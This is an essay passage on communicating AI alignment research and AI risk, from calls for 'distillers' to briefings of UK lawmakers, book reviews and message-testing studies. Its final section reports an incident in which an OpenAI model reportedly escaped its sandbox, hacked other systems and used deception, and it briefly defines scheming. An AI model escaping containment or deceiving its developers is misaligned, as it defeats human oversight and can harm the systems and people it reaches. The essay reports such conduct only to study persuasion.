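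Wentworth described two kinds of distiller. An independent distiller takes published research and explains what it is for, adds new examples and finds the intuitive idea behind the mathematics. His example was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment, although Miles aims at a more popular audience than Wentworth had in mind. An adjunct distiller works with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up their thinking. Mark Xu had done this for the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. An adjunct can save the researchers time, and can also speed up the research itself by coming up with good examples.

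Wentworth expected the scarce skill to be inventing examples while reading or discussing mathematics. A distiller also has to close most of the gap between researcher and reader, so that neither has to spend much effort. He advised beginners to pick some research, explain it, and use the explanation to apply for a grant.

Several readers disliked the word "distillation" because distilling a liquid concentrates it, and a dense proof is already concentrated. Its readers need examples, diagrams and several explanations of the same point. One researcher suggested "dilution" instead, because they could often give the core of an idea in a few sentences, but the steps between those sentences were too large for most readers. Others defended "distillation" because a good explainer does remove the jargon and leave the main idea. The complaint has some practical merit, since a beginner asked to "distil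 this paper" may well write a summary, which leaves out even more steps than the paper did.

A more useful suggestion was to borrow a method from product design. The writer sits beside someone from the target audience, asks them to think aloud as they read, and watches where they get stuck. This is a practical form of Hanson's advice to find people at the right level and see what works. It is better than asking readers whether they understood, since readers are poor judges of that. It would still have missed the biochemistry student's misunderstanding, because the student had a fluent but wrong explanation. Giving readers a problem to solve at the end would catch that kind of error.

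### What the call produced

Prize contests followed, but they mostly produced distillations rather than the distillers Wentworth had asked for. A training programme for new alignment researchers also included distillation in its curriculum. One longtime LessWrong user later said that some of the results were great, but so many were mediocre that the user now flinched at seeing "distillation" in a title. Good distillation takes a lot of skill, and most of the writers were beginners trying to learn the subject.

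A critic had predicted this, arguing that encouragement and prize money work only if many people can already explain things well, but that hardly anyone can do so reliably and nobody has written down how. The critic preferred to study explanation as a science and work out which techniques make an explanation succeed. Wentworth broadly agreed, and conceded that his post, though it took little effort and was worth writing, had not addressed the main bottleneck. But he thought good explainers should be unusually easy to identify, because their work is public and even non-experts can judge it. He thought the main danger was the illusion of transparency, which readers can mostly avoid by using what they think they have learned.

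Many of the failed distillations still taught their writers something. One researcher who had spent months explaining existing work suspected that they had learned more from writing the explanations than anyone would from reading them. That is a good reason to assign distillation as an exercise, but not to publish every result.

Academic customs may also discourage people who could do it well. Another commenter had rewritten a chapter of a handbook on the biology of ageing in livelier language for a blog, fully crediting the original author, but worried that academics would see this as plagiarism, or at least laziness. This is one person's fear, but it fits Wentworth's impression that the work was going undone.

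### Who should pay for clear writing

On 29 April 2023, Nicholas Kross published "No, *You* Need to Write Clearer", a post for people in alignment research. Kross had seen an online complaint about how Yudkowsky communicates. The complaint gave no details, but Kross eventually found some in a reply to a comment, where Yudkowsky was accused of saying confusing things and then blaming others for misunderstanding him.

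Kross thought the whole field had this problem because it has no shared foundation. Biologists can send a newcomer to a textbook, but alignment researchers disagree even about the basics, so no writer can assume that readers share their premises, even if everybody has read the Sequences. Kross therefore put the whole burden on writers, advising them to include every step they skipped in their heads, draw simple diagrams, explain each concept in several ways and link to their assumptions. They should write as if to a child, even to the point of self-parody.

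One commenter replied that this ignored the effort involved. Writing for colleagues who accept the same rough premises takes less work, and the commenter thought this was often worth it even if other people had trouble following. Explaining an idea only in person, to the people you talk to regularly, can take even less work.

Whether fuller explanation is worth the effort depends heavily on the number of readers. Suppose forty extra hours of writing would save each reader half an hour. The work breaks even at eighty readers, so it makes no sense for a memo to five colleagues, who can just ask. For a post that a thousand people will read, it saves a net 460 hours. The saving per reader can also be much larger than half an hour. Another commenter had lost hours or days of research time to physics papers that skipped several steps and called them trivial. A mathematician had worked in two branches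 of geometry, one that expects authors to explain themselves fully and one that tolerates incomplete explanations and sometimes moves faster as a result. The mathematician was still sceptical of expecting less explanation from researchers.

Other critics doubted that Kross's methods would produce clarity. Readers outside the community are unlikely to finish a long piece on a subject they already suspect is silly, so a short argument may work better for them than a complete one. But another commenter had never seen an argument for AI risk that was both short and complete, so writers who want to reach outsiders may have to choose what to leave out.

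Kross had set out to write the post as clearly as possible but still assumed the vocabulary of a regular LessWrong reader. A college teacher who admired the post found it a slog and listed the terms they did not know, including "inferential gaps", "object-level" and "general intelligence factor g". The teacher then rewrote one section in plainer words, mostly through small changes such as replacing "writings" with "what they've read".

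Kross accepted much of the criticism. On 2 May 2023 he added a note at the top admitting that the article had its own clarity problems. He conceded that clarity matters less within small groups who already share assumptions, but said the field as a whole is too large and divided to count as such a group. In October he added that he had forgotten about half-formed ideas, which nobody can yet explain well. For those he suggested a chat server, a short informal post or a draft sent to a friend.

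## Explaining AI risk to the public and lawmakers, 2022 to 2026

The college teacher who rewrote part of Kross's post mostly replaced hard words with easier ones, which is enough when the reader lacks only the vocabulary. The LessWrong user jemist discussed readers who lack more than that in a 2024 post, *The Best Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* ("Yud" is short for Yudkowsky). Jemist thought that people explaining AI risk to laypeople often shorten and simplify the text without thinking enough about the information in it.

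Sometimes the sentences get simpler but the concepts stay as they were. jemist's example seems to be the "powerful black boxes" argument from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. It has four points:

1. People have mostly developed technology by understanding how it works.
2. Developers make AI systems by "repeatedly modifying random systems in the direction of desired behaviors", so they don't understand the mechanisms that result.
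3. Systems that nobody understands are more likely to do unwanted things.
4. If such systems are powerful, the results could be catastrophic.

jemist expected most people to understand every word of the second point but not the point itself. It reminds readers who already know how developers train an AI system of what they know, and gives other readers very little. jemist's version takes the idea more slowly. The computer learns to produce certain desired outputs, but humans do not tell it how, so they often have no idea why it behaves as it does. jemist also asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a version, and liked its second point less. A commenter liked it more, because Claude had written "do what we want" where jemist had written "outputs", which is a programmer's word. Even a writer who was correcting this very mistake had missed a piece of jargon.

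Other texts include details that don't matter. A poster for the campaign group Pause AI showed a narrow AI learning chess by playing it, and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) inventing a chess AI to use as a tool. jemist's partner took this to mean that an AGI is an AI that makes chess AIs, when the important difference is that an AGI can do many kinds of task. Some texts are so compressed that they no longer sound human. One summary of the argument that a more intelligent species tends to dominate had an orangutan using a stick "to control juice" while humans control the orangutan. jemist replaced this example with one about chimpanzees, which are stronger than humans but live in zoos because humans are more intelligent, and asked whether chimps are better off because humans exist.

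One commenter still preferred the original question, whether orangutans should have invented humans. Another rejected the comparison, arguing that apes did not invent humans and that evolution is nothing like how companies train AI. That reader had understood the argument and thought it was bad, so better wording would not have helped. A drama teacher doubted that the rewrites were simple enough and guessed that about ten of the hundred people the teacher regularly deals with would understand them in twenty seconds.

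jemist had not tested any of the rewrites. The essay's suggested check is to imagine a reader summarizing the argument back, which is weaker than the paraphrasing that misled Yudkowsky in 2002, since here the writer makes up the listener too.

In the main round of AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, people estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one argument, and estimated again. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, with 20% of people moving up and 15% moving down. The black-box argument was among the least effective, but the pollsters had already thought it one of the weakest, so its wording may not be the reason. They also included a dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, so someone who finds an argument for AI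 risk compelling has not necessarily noticed what it says.

### Briefing parliamentarians

A face-to-face meeting gives the explainer more time and a chance to notice confusion. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings with UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Leticia García Martínez is a policy advisor at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. Her audience was split about evenly among the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures. Some 80% to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks such as drafting a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and that even those were not very good.

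García Martínez quotes Yudkowsky's advice to go back two or more steps, and builds her pitch on it. She assumes no prior knowledge and replaces terms such as "AGI", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" with plain descriptions. She also warns against mentioning scheming, in which an AI system covertly works against its developers' intentions, before the listener knows how AI systems work. She starts by explaining that engineers write ordinary software line by line and broadly understand it. AI developers instead feed large amounts of data to a neural network, which learns patterns from it, and they learn little by looking inside the network afterwards. A listener who understands this will find it less strange that a system might do something nobody programmed.

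This is the black-box argument with the missing steps included. García Martínez sums it up with a borrowed slogan, "AI is grown, not built", because lawmakers who back a campaign have to explain their support in their own words. But a lawmaker can repeat the slogan and still believe that engineers could find and delete the faulty line of code.

Some missing steps emerged in conversation. One parliamentarian was not worried about dangerous AI systems, believing that a company's board would stop them. Others assumed that an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme. When somebody says only that "it won't happen", García Martínez advises asking questions until the belief behind the answer comes out. Someone writing a leaflet would have to guess these beliefs in advance.

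She also notes that an advocate who opens with "AI poses an extinction risk" immediately has to prove it to somebody who has no background in the subject and no reason to trust them. García Martínez prefers to open with the one-sentence statement from 2023 in which AI scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She hands over the list of signatories and explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. She then says that she too was surprised to see the people building the technology on the list and wondered what was worrying them, and she starts her explanation from that question.

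The names give a lawmaker a reason to sit through the explanation, and they address the problem Yudkowsky described in 2007, that a person making a claim with no visible support looks like a crank. They do not shorten the inferential distance, since a lawmaker who has read them knows no more about AI than before. They may also lead the lawmaker to skip the explanation and defer to the experts. The names do not persuade everyone, either. Some parliamentarians told García Martínez that the company heads were hyping their products to attract investment, and in the AI Impacts poll the argument from expert opinion raised people's estimates the least. A commenter suggested that the experts may have sounded reassuring, because the argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, while participants had started at 24% on average.

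Of the lawmakers García Martínez met, one in three publicly backed ControlAI's campaign statement, which mentions extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. That is a high share, given that most of them barely knew the subject. But their support doesn't show how well they understood it or how much her explanation contributed. No comparison group got the list of names and the request for support without the explanation, or with the explanation in jargon. She also brought newspaper articles and a poll in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. The lawmakers had agreed to a meeting, which probably made them more receptive than their colleagues.

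García Martínez's follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians and the rest with staff alone. More than 100 parliamentarians had backed the statement. The first ten or so were the hardest to win, and ControlAI kept refining its explanation while seeking their support. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues, and signing looked less risky because others had done it. García Martínez also credits the spread of sexualized deepfakes and the visible pace of AI progress. The explanation had probably improved by then as well, but these other changes make its effect even harder to isolate.

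By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 supporters, and about 48.5% of the politicians who were not yet supporters when they came to a meeting had signed. These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which lgonza wrote with another member of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded. The two compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, had signed up about 45 parliamentarians a year, while ControlAI's total works out to about 94 a year. ControlAI was recruiting fast, on an unfamiliar subject and with about three people doing the briefings. But the campaigns differed in their methods, their causes and what they asked of politicians, so we can't tell from the comparison whether ControlAI recruited faster because it started its explanations further back.

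### Yudkowsky's own attempt

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book is the clearest test, among Yudkowsky's writings on AI, of whether he can aim low. It makes its case to a broad audience in about 60,000 words, roughly a twentieth of the length of the Sequences. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* points out that every chapter opens with a parable, and these stories need no technical background.

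Reviewers disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had followed his own advice to aim low in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* came from a reader who had read several popular introductions to AI, still wanted a simple, clear statement of Yudkowsky's case, and "mostly got it" from the book. Transformer's *Book Review* called the book a chore to read and said this was a shame because it should have been a wake-up call. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the EA Forum, called the book vague and its argument completely abstract. The reviewer had hoped to learn in detail how modern AI systems work, why advanced ones might be dangerous and why current safety methods would probably fail.

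In *More Was Possible*, Collier found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing and slightly less condescending, but also much less coherent. She complained of examples that don't quite make sense and premises that the authors never fully explain. If she is right, the authors made the book easier to read partly by leaving out steps, the mistake jemist had described a year earlier.

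Other critics understood the argument but disagreed with it, and clearer writing would not have answered their objections. Yudkowsky and Soares list disasters that people played down in advance, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) replied that history is also full of predicted disasters that never came, including Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. The reviewer granted that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) objected, as its title indicates, to the state of the evidence. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* was rude about the writing, but it also argued that the book's proposal for military strikes on forbidden AI research could start a nuclear war.

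The reviews are a poor measure of how well the book explains its subject to newcomers, because many of the reviewers already knew it and none questioned a group of newcomers who had read the book. Collier admitted that the book was not for people like her and that she couldn't guess whether its intended readers would find it convincing. She was right to be cautious, because in Hinds's experiments the most experienced people were the worst at predicting how beginners would do.

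The nearest thing to a test took place at Harvard in March 2026, when Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience before and after an hour-long event on the book (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before taking audience questions. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

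The rise depended heavily on how much people already knew. Among the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 points. Among the 32 who knew a great deal, the average rose by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. These results would be expected if the event supplied steps that newcomers lacked and experts already had. But newcomers may also have weaker opinions that any confident speaker can shift. Their confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after a single hour. The study had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares was the speaker and an author of both the book and the study.

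People who are unfamiliar with an argument are not always open to it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Explaining those ideas might make some of them more concerned, but concern may also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its safety, and those who find the arguments weak have a good reason to stop.

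### Experiments with messages

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity, and a control group read none. In two of the experiments, the headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 5. People stayed more worried about immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and the headlines did not consistently reduce that worry. The headlines supplied almost none of the steps in the argument, so when people become more worried after a long explanation, they may be reacting to the claim rather than to the reasoning.

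Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it when the content stays the same. In the main experiment, 718 participants read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Half of the versions used human terms, such as "how they think", and the other half avoided them. For both kinds of system combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference on 12 of 13 measures of opinion and was inconclusive on the other.

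Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI and came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change and no change, of about 147,000 to 1 for the effect on society and 37 to 1 for safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the articles changed readers' views about humans losing control of AI. Substance therefore seems to have mattered more than style, as jemist would expect, although swapping human terms for mechanical ones doesn't necessarily make a text easier. The results also leave out the readers who understood least, because only those who passed a comprehension test were counted.

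| Study | People | What they read or heard | Average change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | about 500 | one short argument | +1.3 points in the estimated chance of disaster | a dummy argument about music |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 3,000 and 4,800, split into groups | five headlines | +0.28 and +0.25 on a five-point scale | people who saw no headlines |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | an hour-long event | +6 points in the estimated chance of disaster | none |

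An advocate can also avoid a long explanation by talking about something closer to the listener's experience. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes, four messages at a time, and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. Inferential distance offers a simpler explanation, which is that people already know what losing a job means, but a one-sentence message is too short to explain the steps that lead to extinction.

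The method measures which messages people prefer, so the existential messages could have ranked last and still worried people. It is also weak evidence of how a message would work in a 45-minute meeting. Staffers and MPs had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians did.

Changing the subject also has a drawback. A commenter on jemist's essay proposed telling people that AI will let dictators rule without needing anyone's loyalty, because this is easier to grasp than self-improving AI and might lead to the same policies. The argument is only one step from what listeners already know, but it leads them to a different conclusion, so they may support remedies that address dictatorship and do nothing about an AI that escapes everyone's control. García Martínez's rule is to give every audience the same message, partly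 because politicians tell each other what they have heard.

### When events do the explaining

By the summer of 2026, advocates could point to AI incidents that had already happened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which people registered their reactions as they listened to a script. In July, participants heard that catastrophe was worth worrying about because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced the warnings with a plain account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. People who would earlier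 have called catastrophic risk fearmongering now found it plausible.

Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect, and the August script differed in other ways. It admitted that the subject sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Still, the result fits the idea of inferential distance. In early 2025 García Martínez had to explain how developers train AI before she could suggest that a system might act against their wishes. After the incident, the argument itself was shorter, because an explainer could begin with an AI that had done so and describe the training only if the listener asked why.

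Lawmakers were also hearing about such events without advocates' help. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions about the attack and OpenAI's response, while Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bipartisan briefing on the dangers of AI. A campaigner who rewrote a pitch in spring and won more support in autumn could easily credit the rewrite rather than the news. To find out whether the rewrite helped, the campaigner would have to try both pitches on similar audiences in the same week.
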